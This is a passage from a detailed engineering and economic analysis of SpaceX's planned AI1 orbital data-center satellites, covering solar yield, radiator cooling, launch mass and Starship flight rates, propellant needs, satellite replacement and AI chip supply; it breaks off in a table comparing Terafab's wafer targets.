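Musk expects a solar panel to produce about five times as much power in orbit as on the ground, but whether he is right depends on where the ground panel would be. Manufacturers rate panels under a lamp that delivers 1,000 watts per square meter, about what the midday Sun provides on a clear day. Sunlight in orbit is 1.36 times as strong and present 96 percent of the time, so a new panel would average about 1.31 times its rated power over a year.

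On the ground the average is around a quarter of the rating, though Forethought uses 28 to 32 percent for good sites. Dividing the orbital yield by each of these gives the advantage of going to space:

| Average output on the ground, as a share of rating | Advantage in orbit, new panel | Advantage averaged over five years of aging in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 28% | 4.7 times | 3.8 times |
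| 32% | 4.1 times | 3.3 times |

Musk's figure is therefore right for a new panel compared with a typical American solar farm. The advantage is three to four times when the comparison is with a good desert site and the panels in orbit age at Forethought's rate. Silicon also converts a slightly smaller share of sunlight in space, because more of the light there is ultraviolet and infrared, which would reduce the advantage by up to another tenth. Forethought's own range is three to five times.

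A steady supply may matter more than the higher yield. A gigawatt of AI1 satellites could compute through their longest eclipses on about 0.35 gigawatt-hours of batteries, while a solar-powered site on the ground would need 15 gigawatt-hours for a long night. Forethought estimates that a ground site would need about 80 gigawatt-hours to get through several cloudy days without burning gas, and that the batteries would make up 69 percent of the cost of its power system.

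### How large the radiators must be

On Earth, a data center gives its heat to air or water. In a vacuum the only way to lose heat is to radiate it, and the Stefan-Boltzmann law says how fast a surface does this. For a flat panel that emits from both faces:

heat emitted = 2 × ε × σ × A × T⁴

A is the area of the panel and T its temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273). The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity, ε, is the fraction of a perfect emitter's radiation that the surface gives off at the same temperature. White radiator paints reach about 0.9.

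Musk's figure of 1,400 watts per square meter of panel means each face radiates 700 watts per square meter. Solving the equation for temperature gives 342 kelvins, or 69 °C. A radiator of AI1's published size, 110 square meters, is therefore large enough to shed 150 kilowatts if it can run that hot.

The radiator would have to run a little hotter because it also absorbs heat. AI1's radiators are edge-on to the Sun, so they absorb little direct sunlight. But Earth emits about 240 watts of infrared light per square meter, and at an altitude of 600 kilometers, Earth takes up roughly a quarter of the effective view from each face of an upright panel. The two faces together would absorb about 100 watts per square meter of panel. To shed a net 1,400 watts per square meter, the radiator would have to be at 75 °C.

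Forethought allows 137 watts for absorbed heat, mostly from sunlight on one face, which a radiator edge-on to the Sun avoids. It counts only about 5 watts of infrared from Earth because its formula assumes that white paint reflects infrared as well as it reflects sunlight. That figure is too low, since a surface that emits infrared well also absorbs it well. For AI1, the avoided sunlight and the additional infrared nearly cancel.

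The fourth power in the law makes temperature very important. These areas are for 150 kilowatts at an emissivity of 0.9:

| Radiator temperature | Heat emitted per square meter of panel | Panel area, no absorbed heat | Panel area, with 100 watts absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 754 watts | 199 m² | 229 m² |
| 40 °C | 981 watts | 153 m² | 170 m² |
| 60 °C | 1,257 watts | 119 m² | 130 m² |
| 69 °C | 1,400 watts | 107 m² | 115 m² |
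| 80 °C | 1,587 watts | 94 m² | 101 m² |
| 100 °C | 1,979 watts | 76 m² | 80 m² |

### What the chips and coolant allow

Heat flows only from hotter things to cooler ones, so the chips must be hotter than the radiator. Turyshev writes the chip's temperature as the radiator's temperature plus the drops in temperature as heat moves through the chip's packaging, into the cold plate, along the coolant loop and across the radiator panel.

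According to Forethought, modern AI chips automatically slow down at about 83 to 85 °C, and the coolant usually has to be 15 to 25 degrees cooler than the chip. Forethought puts the practical ceiling for coolant at 40 to 60 °C. Musk wrote on X in January that graphics processors are designed to operate at 370 kelvins (97 °C). Van Berkel then used that figure as the radiator's temperature. Even if a chip can survive at 97 °C, its radiator has to be much cooler, so van Berkel's radiator areas are too small.

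With 110 square meters of panel and Earth's heat included, AI1's radiators would settle at about 73 °C at the peak load of 150 kilowatts and about 55 °C at the average of 120. The average load fits within Forethought's range for the coolant, but the peak does not. Short peaks are workable because the metal and coolant take a few minutes to warm up. Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack, the model for AI1's computer, accepts cooling water at 45 °C. Water that enters the radiator at about 65 °C and leaves at 45 °C would average 55 °C, which matches the radiator's temperature at AI1's average load but leaves little margin.

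SpaceX could make the radiators smaller by adding a heat pump, which works like a refrigerator and would let them run hotter than the chips, but the extra solar panels needed to power it would probably take up more area than it saved. Suppose a pump takes in 120 kilowatts of heat at 55 °C, releases it at 100 °C, and is half as efficient as theory allows. It would need about 33 kilowatts of electricity. The radiators would shrink by about 30 square meters, but the solar array would have to grow by about 130 square meters. Forethought also concluded that heat pumps were not worthwhile.

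Ordinary circulation pumps use far less power. If a water-like coolant warms by 10 degrees as it passes the chips, it takes about 3.6 kilograms of coolant per second to carry away 150 kilowatts of heat. Pumping it around a loop with moderate resistance might take 1.5 kilowatts, or one percent of the satellite's power. Limiting the warming to 5 degrees would keep the hottest chips cooler but require twice the flow. Resistance rises steeply with flow, so the pumps could need around eight times as much power.

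### The International Space Station's radiators

Critics often compare AI1 with the International Space Station, whose main cooling system sheds about 70 kilowatts, half the heat of one GB300 rack. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft spans wider than a Boeing* gives the area of the station's radiators as 422 square meters and credits the figure to SemiAnalysis, but *To Boldly Go*, by Nishball and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, gives 325. The station therefore sheds between 166 and 215 watts per square meter, and Musk expects AI1 to shed seven to eight times as much per square meter.

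Nearly all of the difference comes from temperature rather than a leap in technology. The station uses the same basic steps as AI1. Its cold plates and heat exchangers collect the heat, loops of liquid ammonia carry it outside, and large radiators emit it (NASA, 2021). But the system has to keep cabins comfortable for people, so its coolant is much colder than a computer's. Forethought puts the ammonia leaving the radiators at about −40 °C.

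At −40 °C, a two-sided panel emits only about 300 watts per square meter. If it absorbs 100 to 135 watts from its surroundings, it sheds a net 165 to 200, close to what the station achieves. At 69 °C, the same panel would shed about 1,300. The station's radiators perform poorly because they are cold, so they are a poor guide to what a hot radiator can do.

The station's radiators show the weight problem more clearly. Forethought estimates that they shed about 13 watts per kilogram, so radiators built the same way for 150 kilowatts would weigh 11.5 tons, more than five times as much as a whole AI1. Running the radiators hotter would cut much of this weight. NASA's Marshall center has tested carbon-composite radiators on the ground that shed about seven times as much heat per kilogram as conventional metal fins. Forethought thinks thin carbon panels could shed 175 watts per kilogram or more,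 but nobody has flown such panels at this size.

The station's engineers also had to keep its ammonia coolant from freezing. Ammonia freezes at −77.7 °C, and the radiators face surroundings as cold as −102.8 °C, according to *Thermal/Vacuum Testing of an International Space Station Active Thermal Control System Radiator* (1996). AI1 could have the same problem whenever its chips stop. An idle radiator that absorbs only 100 watts per square meter from Earth would eventually cool to about −95 °C. If SpaceX paused all the chips during a 21-minute eclipse, a half-ton radiator could fall below −40 °C before the eclipse ended. SpaceX would need a coolant that stays liquid at these temperatures, or would have to keep some chips running as heaters.

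### An independent sizing

Turyshev worked out the areas for a satellite that delivers one megawatt to its chips: 5,640 square meters of solar panel and 2,500 of radiator. Scaling these down to AI1's average of 120 kilowatts allows a direct comparison:

| | AI1, from Musk's figures | Turyshev's base case, scaled to 120 kilowatts |
|---|---|---|
| Total electricity, all of it becoming heat | 150 kilowatts | 150 kilowatts |
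| Solar array | 600 m² | 677 m² |
| Radiating surface, counting both faces | 214 m² | 300 m² |
| Radiator panel, if both faces emit | 107 m² | 150 m² |

The total power matches because Turyshev adds 25 percent to the chips' power to run pumps, communications and other equipment. The published radiator sizes differ less than they seem to, because Musk counts the area of the panel and Turyshev counts the surface that emits heat. A panel that radiates from both faces has twice as much emitting surface as panel area, so Turyshev's 300 square meters of surface would fit on 150 square meters of panel.

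The remaining gap of 40 percent comes from Turyshev's less favorable assumptions. He assumes a radiator at 350 kelvins (77 °C), slightly hotter than Musk's figure implies. But he also assumes that other parts of the satellite block 15 percent of the radiator's view of space, and that each square meter of its surface absorbs 150 watts. This is about three times the infrared AI1 would receive from Earth, so it also allows for some sunlight and heat from the satellite itself.

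AI1 needs some allowance of this kind because its radiators stand at right angles to a very large solar array, whose back is at about 45 °C, and they can't usefully shed heat toward it. With 15 percent of the view blocked and 100 watts absorbed from Earth, a radiator at 55 °C would need about 130 square meters to handle the average load, roughly a fifth more than SpaceX has published. The extra area would make the satellite heavier but would not change whether it could work.

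The solar array gets less attention than the radiators but has less margin. Turyshev assumes better panels than AI1's, at 300 watts per square meter, yet his array is still larger. He adds 28 percent to the minimum area to allow for conversion losses, time in shadow and aging. With the same allowances and Musk's 250 watts per square meter, AI1 would need about 810 square meters to deliver 120 kilowatts to its chips for the whole mission. Unless 250 watts is already the output of an aged panel, AI1 will need an array a third larger or will have to run fewer chips as the panels age.

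### Whether cooling is easier in space

Musk's claim that cooling is easier in space holds for energy use. According to Forethought, Google and Meta, whose data centers are among the most efficient, spend 7 to 10 percent of their electricity on cooling. AI1's pumps might use about one percent, which is consistent with SpaceX's claim of a tenfold saving. The satellite also uses no water.

Cooling hardware is harder to build and maintain in orbit than on the ground, where a fan-cooled unit about the size of a van can cool one rack and a technician can fix it. AI1 needs a radiator larger than half a volleyball court that folds up for launch, unfolds without help and holds liquid that must not leak for five years. Nishball and colleagues call cooling "the largest structural constraint for orbital compute" and reject the idea that the cold of space makes it free. A vacuum has no air to carry heat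 away, so a hot object cools more slowly there than in a breeze.

A gigawatt of AI1 satellites would consist of about 8,300 separate machines, each shedding its own 120 kilowatts, and adding more of them would not make any one radiator larger. Some critics say that heat rules the plan out, and the popular version of their argument is that space has no air to cool a gigawatt of chips. Varma, a physicist, describes this argument in *Musk's Space Data Centers Are a Bet That Moore's Law Stays Slow* but does not accept that it settles the matter, and the calculation for AI1 supports him.

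The better objection, which Scientific American raises, is that large radiators add significant mass that rockets have to lift. Forethought expects them to make up 8 to 13 percent of the system's mass, but the most pessimistic estimate it found was 60 percent. Radiators that heavy would still cool the chips, but they would leave less of each launch's payload for computing hardware.

### Pumps, leaks and micrometeoroids

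AI1's cooling system has moving parts that nobody will be able to repair. On the space station, an ammonia pump failed in 2010 and spacewalking astronauts had to replace it, according to Space.com's infographic *International Space Station's Cooling System*. In May 2013, the crew reported an ammonia leak near the same place. SpaceX plans to give AI1 redundant pumping loops and shielding against micrometeoroids, Quartz reported. A second loop helps if a pump stops, but both loops may depend on the same radiator panels.

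Micrometeoroids and small pieces of debris are a greater danger to a liquid radiator than to a solar array. A tiny hole in the array destroys a cell or two. A hole in a coolant channel can drain a whole loop. Turyshev gives the chance of getting through a mission with no punctures as

P₀ = exp(−rate × area × time)

where the rate is the number of punctures per square meter per year. For AI1's 110 square meters and a life of five years, 99 percent of satellites would escape only if each square meter went an average of 55,000 years between punctures. If the average were 1,000 years, about 42 percent of the satellites would have at least one. The true rate depends on the orbit, the shielding and how much of the panel consists of coolant channels, and SpaceX can improve the last two at the cost of some weight.

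SpaceX can also limit the damage by dividing the radiator into sections with valves between them. If a puncture shut off one section in ten, the rest could carry the full load by running about 9 degrees hotter, or the satellite could do a tenth less work. The space station needs near-perfect cooling because people live there, but SpaceX can tolerate losing individual satellites, as long as it does not lose too many too early.

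### How far Starlink experience carries over

In March, Musk answered doubts about cooling by telling SpaceNews it was "safe to say SpaceX knows how to do heat rejection in space", and pointed to the company's thousands of Starlink satellites. SpaceX has learned from them how to mass-produce large silicon solar arrays, unfold them reliably and keep them pointed at the Sun. Forethought found no confirmed failures from debris strikes in about 27,000 satellite-years of Starlink flight. That is good evidence that the arrays and electronics can survive debris, but weaker evidence that large panels full of pressurized liquid would.

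Starlink satellites also have much less heat to shed than AI1 would. A Starlink V3's solar array produces about 50 kilowatts, but only in sunlight, so the satellite can use about 30 kilowatts on average. AI1's chips would draw four times as much continuously. The V3's predecessor, the V2 Mini, has about 100 square meters of panel. If those panels produced as much power per square meter as the V3's, the V2 Mini would average around 12 kilowatts, a tenth of AI1's load. Starlink satellites also send out some of their power as radio signals, whereas a computer turns nearly all of its power into heat.

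Van Berkel tried to check this using pictures of the V2 Mini. He had calculated that it needed 19 square meters of two-sided radiator, but the radiators he saw were a third to half that size. He most likely overestimated the satellite's power. He assumed 400 watts per square meter of solar panel, twice what Forethought derived for the V3.

He also judged that passive cooling, in which heat spreads to the radiators through conductive material without pumps, "looks plausible" at 100 kilowatts. SpaceX evidently disagrees, since it chose pumped liquid cooling for AI1. Solid metal cannot carry that much heat over several meters without a large drop in temperature, and a cooler radiator sheds less heat.

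In the June video, Ian Dahl of the Starlink team said AI1's radiators were about the same size as the V3's solar arrays, according to The Singju Post's transcript. That is roughly right if he was counting both faces of the radiators, which total 214 square meters against the array's 257. SpaceX's experience with unfolding panels of this size should therefore help. It will still have to learn how to move several kilograms of hot liquid through the radiators every second, across joints that were folded for launch. A prototype would also need to fly for up to a year to go through its first full eclipse season, when the radiators would cool and warm again about 15 times a day.

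## Lifting the satellites: mass, Starship and launch rate

Every square meter of panel and radiator on an AI satellite has to ride to orbit on a rocket. The useful measure is mass per kilowatt: how many kilograms of satellite SpaceX must launch for each kilowatt that reaches the chips. Two steps turn it into a launch rate:

tons per year = capacity added per year × mass per kilowatt

flights per year = tons per year ÷ payload per flight

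If the satellites turn out twice as heavy as planned, the same computing takes twice as many flights.

### How much a kilowatt weighs

SpaceX's figure of 70 kilowatts per ton equals 14.3 kilograms per kilowatt. If that figure is based on AI1's peak power, the satellite weighs about 2.1 tons, or 17.9 kilograms per kilowatt of average computing power.

In his February calculation, Musk assumed 100 kilowatts per ton, or 10 kilograms per kilowatt, without breaking the mass down by component. The first satellite design is 43 percent heavier per kilowatt, though later ones may reach his figure.

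Turyshev estimates a mass of 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt. He includes everything the satellite needs in orbit: solar panels, batteries, radiators, thrusters, communications, shielding, structure and the computer's packaging. He counts only the power the satellite can still deliver at the end of its life, so the mass includes spare panels to offset aging. Panels, batteries and radiators account for 29.4 kilograms per kilowatt. On a satellite that delivers 120 kilowatts, those three would weigh 3.5 tons, and the whole satellite would weigh 4.1 to 7.1 tons.

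A rough weight budget shows how tight AI1's 2.1-ton target is. Radiators made from the thin carbon panels that Forethought considers possible would weigh about 860 kilograms. Solar panels at one kilogram per square meter, which is very light for an array with glass, hinges and a frame, would add 600 kilograms. That leaves less than 700 kilograms for the computer, batteries, thrusters, laser links and structure. The version of Nvidia's 72-chip rack used in data centers on Earth weighs about 1,360 kilograms. SpaceX can leave out the steel cabinet and redesign the power equipment, but it would still have to remove more than half the weight. AI1 can meet its target only if nearly every part is close to the lightest that engineers think possible. Three or four tons is a safer assumption for the first satellites.

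### From kilograms to flights

SpaceX designed the current version of Starship, V3, to carry about 100 tons to low orbit. Musk has given 200 tons as the aim for a larger version 4. With AI1's stated weight, the launch rates are:

| Computing power added per year | Mass per year | Flights at 100 tons | Time between flights at 100 tons | Flights at 200 tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigawatt | 14,300 tons | 143 | 2.6 days | 71 |
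| 10 gigawatts | 143,000 tons | 1,430 | 6.1 hours | 714 |
| 100 gigawatts | 1.43 million tons | 14,300 | 37 minutes | 7,140 |
| 1 terawatt | 14.3 million tons | 143,000 | 3.7 minutes | 71,400 |

If the figure of 70 kilowatts per ton refers to peak power, launching enough satellites to average a gigawatt of computing power would take a quarter more flights, or 179 carrying 100 tons each.

SpaceX now lifts 2,500 tons a year, enough for 175 megawatts of AI1 satellites, so launching the first gigawatt a year would take nearly six times its present capacity. Musk hopes to reach a million tons a year in about three years, which would take 10,000 flights a year. *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?* (Wall, 2026) reports that he is also targeting that many Starship launches a year by 2030. The whole world made a little over 300 orbital launches in 2025.

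Musk's launch and computing targets don't quite match. With AI1 satellites, launching 100 gigawatts a year by the end of 2029 would take 1.43 million tons a year, not one million. Even ten million tons a year, which he described in August as an eventual goal, would amount to 700 gigawatts, 300 gigawatts short of a terawatt.

Heavier satellites widen the gap considerably:

| Mass per kilowatt | Flights for 1 gigawatt, at 100 tons | Flights for 1 gigawatt, at 200 tons | Time between flights for 1 terawatt a year, at 100 tons |
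|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg (Musk, February) | 100 | 50 | 5.3 minutes |
| 14.3 kg (AI1) | 143 | 71 | 3.7 minutes |
| 34 kg (Turyshev, low) | 340 | 170 | 1.5 minutes |
| 59 kg (Turyshev, high) | 590 | 295 | 53 seconds |

At one gigawatt a year, all of these estimates imply a busy launch program, but none is unreasonable given that SpaceX launched 165 Falcon rockets in 2025. At a terawatt a year, even the most favorable estimate implies a launch about every five minutes, around the clock.

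### What fits in one flight

A 100-ton flight could carry 46 AI1 satellites by weight, but they also have to fit inside. An open AI1 spans 70 meters, and SpaceX must fold it into a payload bay about 8 meters wide. If each layer of folded solar panel takes up one to two centimeters, one satellite's panels, radiators and computer would occupy about 11 to 17 cubic meters. Forty-six satellites would then fill 500 to 780 of the around 1,000 cubic meters SpaceX has quoted for the payload volume. They should fit, but without much room for gaps and the machinery that releases them.

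SpaceX has not yet packed a Starship that tightly. According to *SpaceX Launches Starship But Passes Up Booster Catch for Safety's Sake* (Boyle, 2026), Starship is designed to release "dozens" of Starlink V3 satellites at a time. Its two flights to orbit carried 26 each. Each load of 26 had about 6,700 square meters of solar panel, while 46 AI1s would have 27,600. If SpaceX could fit only 26 AI1s on a flight, a gigawatt of average computing would take about 320 flights, even if the rocket could lift more.

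The orbit also reduces the payload. Earth's rotation adds about 420 meters per second to a rocket launched east from South Texas, but doesn't help one bound for AI1's near-polar orbit. Starship's upper stage, which weighs very roughly 150 tons with its landing fuel, must reach the same orbit as its cargo, so all the lost lifting capacity comes out of the payload. If V3 can carry 100 tons eastward, it could carry about two-thirds of that to AI1's orbit, and the 143 flights in the table would become more than 200.

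### Full reuse and rapid reuse

SpaceX reuses Falcon 9's booster but discards the upper stage on every flight, as launch chief Kiko Dontchev noted in ABC News' *SpaceX’s attempt for a Starship double catch was thwarted* (2026). If Starship worked the same way, SpaceX would have to build 39 upper stages a day to launch 100 gigawatts a year.

A fully reusable flight goes like this:

1. The booster, Super Heavy, fires 33 engines and separates from the upper stage after about two and a half minutes.
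2. It turns around and flies back to the launch tower, where two mechanical arms catch it within about seven minutes of liftoff.
3. The upper stage, called Ship, continues to orbit and releases its satellites.
4. Ship waits until Earth's rotation brings the launch site back under its path. On the most recent flight, this took most of a day and 15 trips around the planet.
5. It slows down, re-enters the atmosphere behind a shield of heat-resistant tiles, turns upright and drops into the tower's arms.
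6. Crews put the two stages back together, refuel them and launch again.

Catching the rocket saves the weight of landing legs. Rapid reuse is a stricter goal than full reuse. Musk defined it in June as flying again "without any refurbishment or laborious inspection", according to The Singju Post's transcript.

The time between flights determines how many ships SpaceX must own:

ships in service = flights per day × days from one flight to the next

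At one gigawatt a year, with each ship flying once a month, SpaceX would need about a dozen ships, which it could reasonably build. At 100 gigawatts a year, it would need nearly 1,200 ships flying monthly, or 78 flying every two days. SpaceX can therefore begin with slow refurbishment, but its later targets depend on reuse nearly as quick as an airliner's. Ship's turnaround cannot fall much below a day because of the wait in orbit.

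The heat shield is the part most likely to slow Starship's launch rate. NASA's space shuttle also came back from orbit, but workers had to check and repair its tiles after every mission, and the shortest gap between two launches of the same shuttle was 54 days. SpaceX is still collecting basic evidence on its own tiles. On the latest flight, three of the satellites carried cameras to photograph Ship's heat shield after Ship released them.

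### Starship's record to December 2026

V3 flew four times between May and November. On its first flight, on May 22, one booster engine shut down early and others failed on the way back, according to Spaceflight Now's *Musk praises “epic” Super Heavy-Starship launch* (2026). Spaceflight Now reported that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American launches, then required an investigation before SpaceX could fly again.

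The second V3 flight, on July 24, carried 20 Starlink V3 satellites, according to ABC News' *SpaceX launches Starship on test flight, this time with most advanced Starlinks* (2026). The flight was suborbital, so it delivered nothing to orbit. The booster came down on target but hit the water hard, according to Spaceflight Now's *Super Heavy-Starship rocket chalks up mostly successful test flight* (2026).

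Starship first reached orbit on September 28 and released 26 satellites there. It launched again on November 13 and released another 26, and the tower caught its upper stage, Ship, 22 and a half hours after launch, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test* (2026). SpaceX had hoped to catch the booster too, but diverted it to the Gulf of Mexico after a low-fuel alarm.

A Starlink V3 weighs roughly two tons, so Starship has put about 100 tons of satellites into orbit in total over two flights. The calculations above assume that much per flight.

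Catching Ship was the hardest single step toward full reuse, because it returns from orbit much faster than the booster and has to survive far more heat. But SpaceX has not flown a Ship twice. Musk first said the caught one, Ship 42, could probably fly again after a few weeks of refurbishment, and that immediate reuse would require changes, according to TecStudio's *Elon Musk diz que Starship Ship 42 pode voar de novo* (2026). Within a week he had decided to put it on display instead, according to Wall's *SpaceX will retire 1st Starship upper stage ever caught by 'chopsticks'* (2026), so SpaceX has yet to test that estimate.

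The booster has a longer record. SpaceX caught three version 1 boosters and flew two of them again, but it has never recovered a booster of the current version, V3 (Dinner, 2026, *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test*). The two reused boosters waited 131 and 221 days between launches. SpaceX was still developing the rocket and had little reason to hurry, so these gaps reflect its test schedule more than how fast it could prepare a booster to fly again. Still, the company has not shown quick reuse of either stage.

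Version 4, which is further off, will be 40 percent longer and have nine engines on the upper stage, according to Gene (2026), in *Elon Musk is already planning a bigger Starship*. SpaceX will have to repeat some of its testing on the larger vehicle, as it is now doing with the V3 booster.

### Launch sites and permits

All 15 Starships have taken off from Starbase in South Texas, where the FAA allows 25 launches a year. Twenty-five flights carrying 100 tons each could lift 175 megawatts of AI1 satellites if SpaceX launched nothing else.

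SpaceX has asked for far more launches. The FAA's *Notice of Intent to Prepare a Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement* (2026) describes a first phase of up to 100 launches a year and a second of up to 456, with two landings for each launch. The second phase would allow launches only from Monday to Friday. At AI1's stated weight, 456 flights could carry about 3.2 gigawatts of satellites. The FAA is still deciding what its review should cover and was accepting public comments until December 7, according to Jspace News' *FAA extends Starbase comments on SpaceX Starship plan* (2026).

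Even this expansion may not help SpaceX much in launching AI1 satellites. The proposal covers launches in directions from 40 to 115 degrees clockwise from north, roughly northeast to just south of east, but a rocket bound for AI1's orbit has to fly almost due south or north. Turning that far after reaching orbit would take far more propellant than Ship could spare. Unless SpaceX gets permission for other routes, it will probably have to launch the satellites from somewhere else.

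Florida is the obvious candidate for launches to near-polar orbit, since SpaceX has flown Falcon 9 rockets south from there over Cuba. In November, SpaceX expected to begin Starship launches from Florida within a few months. Environmental reviews covered up to 44 launches a year at one of its two Florida sites and up to 76 at the other. Those 120 flights could carry about 0.84 gigawatts at the full 100 tons each, or less because Starship can carry less to a near-polar orbit. SpaceX would therefore need more permits to launch even one gigawatt a year from Florida.

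SpaceX is counting on a new spaceport in Louisiana to meet its larger launch targets. It plans to start building the site in 2027, with ten launch and landing complexes, according to Aviation Week's *SpaceX Unveils 10-Pad Spaceport In Louisiana For Starship* (2026). SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, expects it to launch thousands of Starships a year eventually, The Jerusalem Post reported. Launching 100 gigawatts a year would require a launch every six hours from each of the ten complexes, and launching a terawatt a year would require one every 37 minutes. SpaceX doesn't expect the first Louisiana launch for a few years, so the site can contribute little to Musk's target for the end of 2029.

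A rule the FAA proposed in 2026 could make launch licenses easier to get by letting the agency waive requirements from 13 federal laws, including those on environmental review and endangered species. Johnson (2026), in *The Launch Rate Is Going Up. Our Oversight Should Too*, objected that the FAA wanted these powers while its own forecasts ranged from 500 to 10,000 launches a year. Waivers would save time on paperwork, but SpaceX would still have to build the launch pads.

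AI satellites will also compete with other cargo. SpaceX wants 100,000 Starlink V3 satellites, which would take about 3,800 flights carrying 26 each. NASA is also paying the company to land astronauts on the Moon.

### Propellant

A Starship burns roughly 5,000 tons of propellant, of which about 1,100 tons is liquid methane and the rest liquid oxygen. SpaceX would need these amounts of methane each year at AI1's stated weight:

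| Computing power added per year | Methane per year | Share of US natural gas production |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigawatt | 160,000 tons | 0.02% |
| 100 gigawatts | 16 million tons | 2% |
| 1 terawatt | 160 million tons | about 20% |

Launching a terawatt of satellites a year would take more natural gas than the United States exported in liquefied form in 2025. With satellites at the top of Turyshev's range, it would take more than four-fifths of American gas production. Launching a terawatt a year from Earth is therefore implausible unless the satellites become much lighter or the rocket much more efficient.

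Launching otherwise takes a modest amount of energy. The methane needed to launch one gigawatt of satellites could instead run a gigawatt data center for about 50 days if a power plant burned it. Making the liquid oxygen takes electricity too, perhaps enough for another 12 days. Over five years of operation, the satellites would generate many times that much energy.

Delivering the propellant is a more immediate problem. A tanker truck carries around 20 tons, so fueling one Starship by road takes about 250 truckloads. At 456 launches a year, all on weekdays, Starbase would need more than 400 truckloads on an average launch day. SpaceX plans to avoid this in Louisiana with its own propellant production, power generation and deep-water shipping, according to TechSpot's *SpaceX will build a $100 billion Starbase in Louisiana* (2026).

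### The permanent cost of a five-year life

An AI1 satellite wears out, and SpaceX must launch another one to keep the same computing power in orbit. The launch rate therefore has two parts:

capacity launched per year = growth per year + installed capacity ÷ working life

Suppose SpaceX launches 10 gigawatts a year and every satellite works for exactly five years. After five years it has 50 gigawatts in orbit. From the sixth year on, the same 1,430 annual flights only replace retired satellites. To keep capacity in orbit growing by 10 gigawatts a year, SpaceX would have to double its launch rate.

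Replacements alone for the full constellation of a million AI1 satellites would weigh about 430,000 tons a year. Lifting them would take around 4,300 flights a year, each carrying 100 tons, or 12 flights a day for as long as the constellation existed. If the satellites lasted only four years, that would rise to 15 flights a day.

Data centers on Earth also replace old chips, but their owners can keep the building, the cooling system and the power connection. SpaceX has no plan to repair satellites in orbit, so it would have to launch new panels and radiators along with the new chips, even if the old panels and radiators still worked. Most of the weight it lifts in later years would replace equipment that a ground operator could have kept.

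### How Musk's earlier forecasts turned out

Musk has been aiming at a million tons a year for some time. In January 2020 he wrote that Starship's design goal was three flights a day, so that ten ships could together lift a million tons a year. Nearly seven years later, no ship has flown twice. His dated forecasts have a mixed record:

| When | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Fly the same Falcon 9 booster twice within 24 hours by the end of 2019 | The shortest gap was still nine days in 2025 |
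| September 28, 2019 | Try to reach orbit with Starship in less than six months | Starship reached orbit on September 28, 2026 |
| November 2021 | About a dozen Starship launches in 2022 | None in 2022; the first was in April 2023 |
| August 2022 | Up to 100 SpaceX launches in 2023 | 98, including two Starship tests |
| June 2026 | Full reuse of Starship, "hopefully later this year" | SpaceX caught Ship in November but had not reflown one by early December |

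Musk's predictions of how often SpaceX would fly a rocket that already worked were very close, but he was years too early about when the company would get something to work for the first time. The million-ton goal depends on several firsts, including recovering a V3 booster, reflying a Ship and then turning both around quickly, so his record on first-time achievements is the better guide to it.

Falcon's record gives a sense of how fast SpaceX can increase launches once a rocket's engineering is finished. The company increased its launches about fivefold in four years, from 31 in 2021 to 165 in 2025. Going from 2,500 tons to a million in three years would mean growing more than sevenfold every year. Starship's larger payload would supply part of that increase, but its flight rate has grown little, from two flights in 2023 to four in 2024, five in 2025 and four by early December 2026.

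To meet Musk's first target, SpaceX must launch about 700 satellites in December 2027. At 46 satellites a flight, that would take 15 flights, as many as Starship has made so far.

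## Chips: supply, radiation damage and replacement

Each AI1 will carry 72 AI chips, so the 700 satellites needed to meet Musk's first target would carry about 50,000. Musk has said the satellite will use a version of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, which links 72 Rubin GPUs to 36 Vera central processors, and Nvidia has confirmed this, according to Open Magazine's *SpaceX-Nvidia Orbital AI Supercomputer*. Musk wrote on X in August 2026 that the space version would launch in the fourth quarter of 2027, with a "significant scale-up" in 2028. That leaves at most three months between the first launch and the date by which he hoped to be launching a gigawatt a year, so SpaceX will probably miss the target even if the first launch is on time.

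A Vera Rubin rack on Earth draws 190 to 230 kilowatts, according to industry estimates, well above AI1's peak of 150. SpaceX will have to slow the chips down or switch some off. Slowing them is the better choice, because a chip's power use falls faster than its speed and cooler chips tend to last longer. SpaceX could also use other companies' chips. According to The Singju Post's transcript, Musk said in June that SpaceX would prepare a second design for TPUs, the AI chips Google makes for its own data centers.

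### How many chips the industry makes

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The added capacity grows more slowly when measured in watts, because each generation of chips does more computing per watt.

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate that all the AI chips sold by then needed over 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says that by July AI computing was drawing tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State. These totals for chips in use suggest that manufacturers now add very roughly 10 to 20 gigawatts a year. If annual additions grow by a factor of 1.8 to 2.5 each year, they will reach 100 gigawatts a year between 2028 and 2030.

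Musk's forecast of 100 gigawatts a year for the whole industry is therefore plausible, provided the boom continues. Van Berkel cites a more cautious McKinsey projection, in which additions for training and for inference are each well below 100 gigawatts in 2030.

### What a terawatt of chips requires

In Musk's figure of a billion chips a year, a chip is a piece of silicon as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, about 26 by 33 millimeters. Each Rubin GPU contains two, so AI1's 72 GPUs contain 144. At its peak of 150 kilowatts, the satellite draws about one kilowatt per chip, as Musk assumes.

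Factories print chips on silicon wafers 30 centimeters across, and about 60 of these large chips fit on one. If 70 percent of them work, making a billion working chips a year takes about 24 million wafers, or two million a month. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, can process about 1.4 million wafers a month for all its products.

Memory would be an even bigger obstacle. A Rubin GPU has eight stacks of fast memory, each made of 12 chips. Building a terawatt of these GPUs a year would take 48 billion memory chips. At about 500 usable chips per wafer, that is eight million wafers a month, around four times the world's current memory production.

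Terafab's published target is much smaller. SpaceX and Tesla have told equipment suppliers that they want to make a million wafers a month by 2032, of which 700,000 would be for memory and 300,000 for processors, according to 张 (2026), in *400亿美元大单！马斯克旗下Terafab考虑向ASML采购光刻机*. The same assumptions turn these figures into gigawatts:

| | Terafab's target for 2032 | A terawatt a year |
|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers per month | 300,000 | 2 million |
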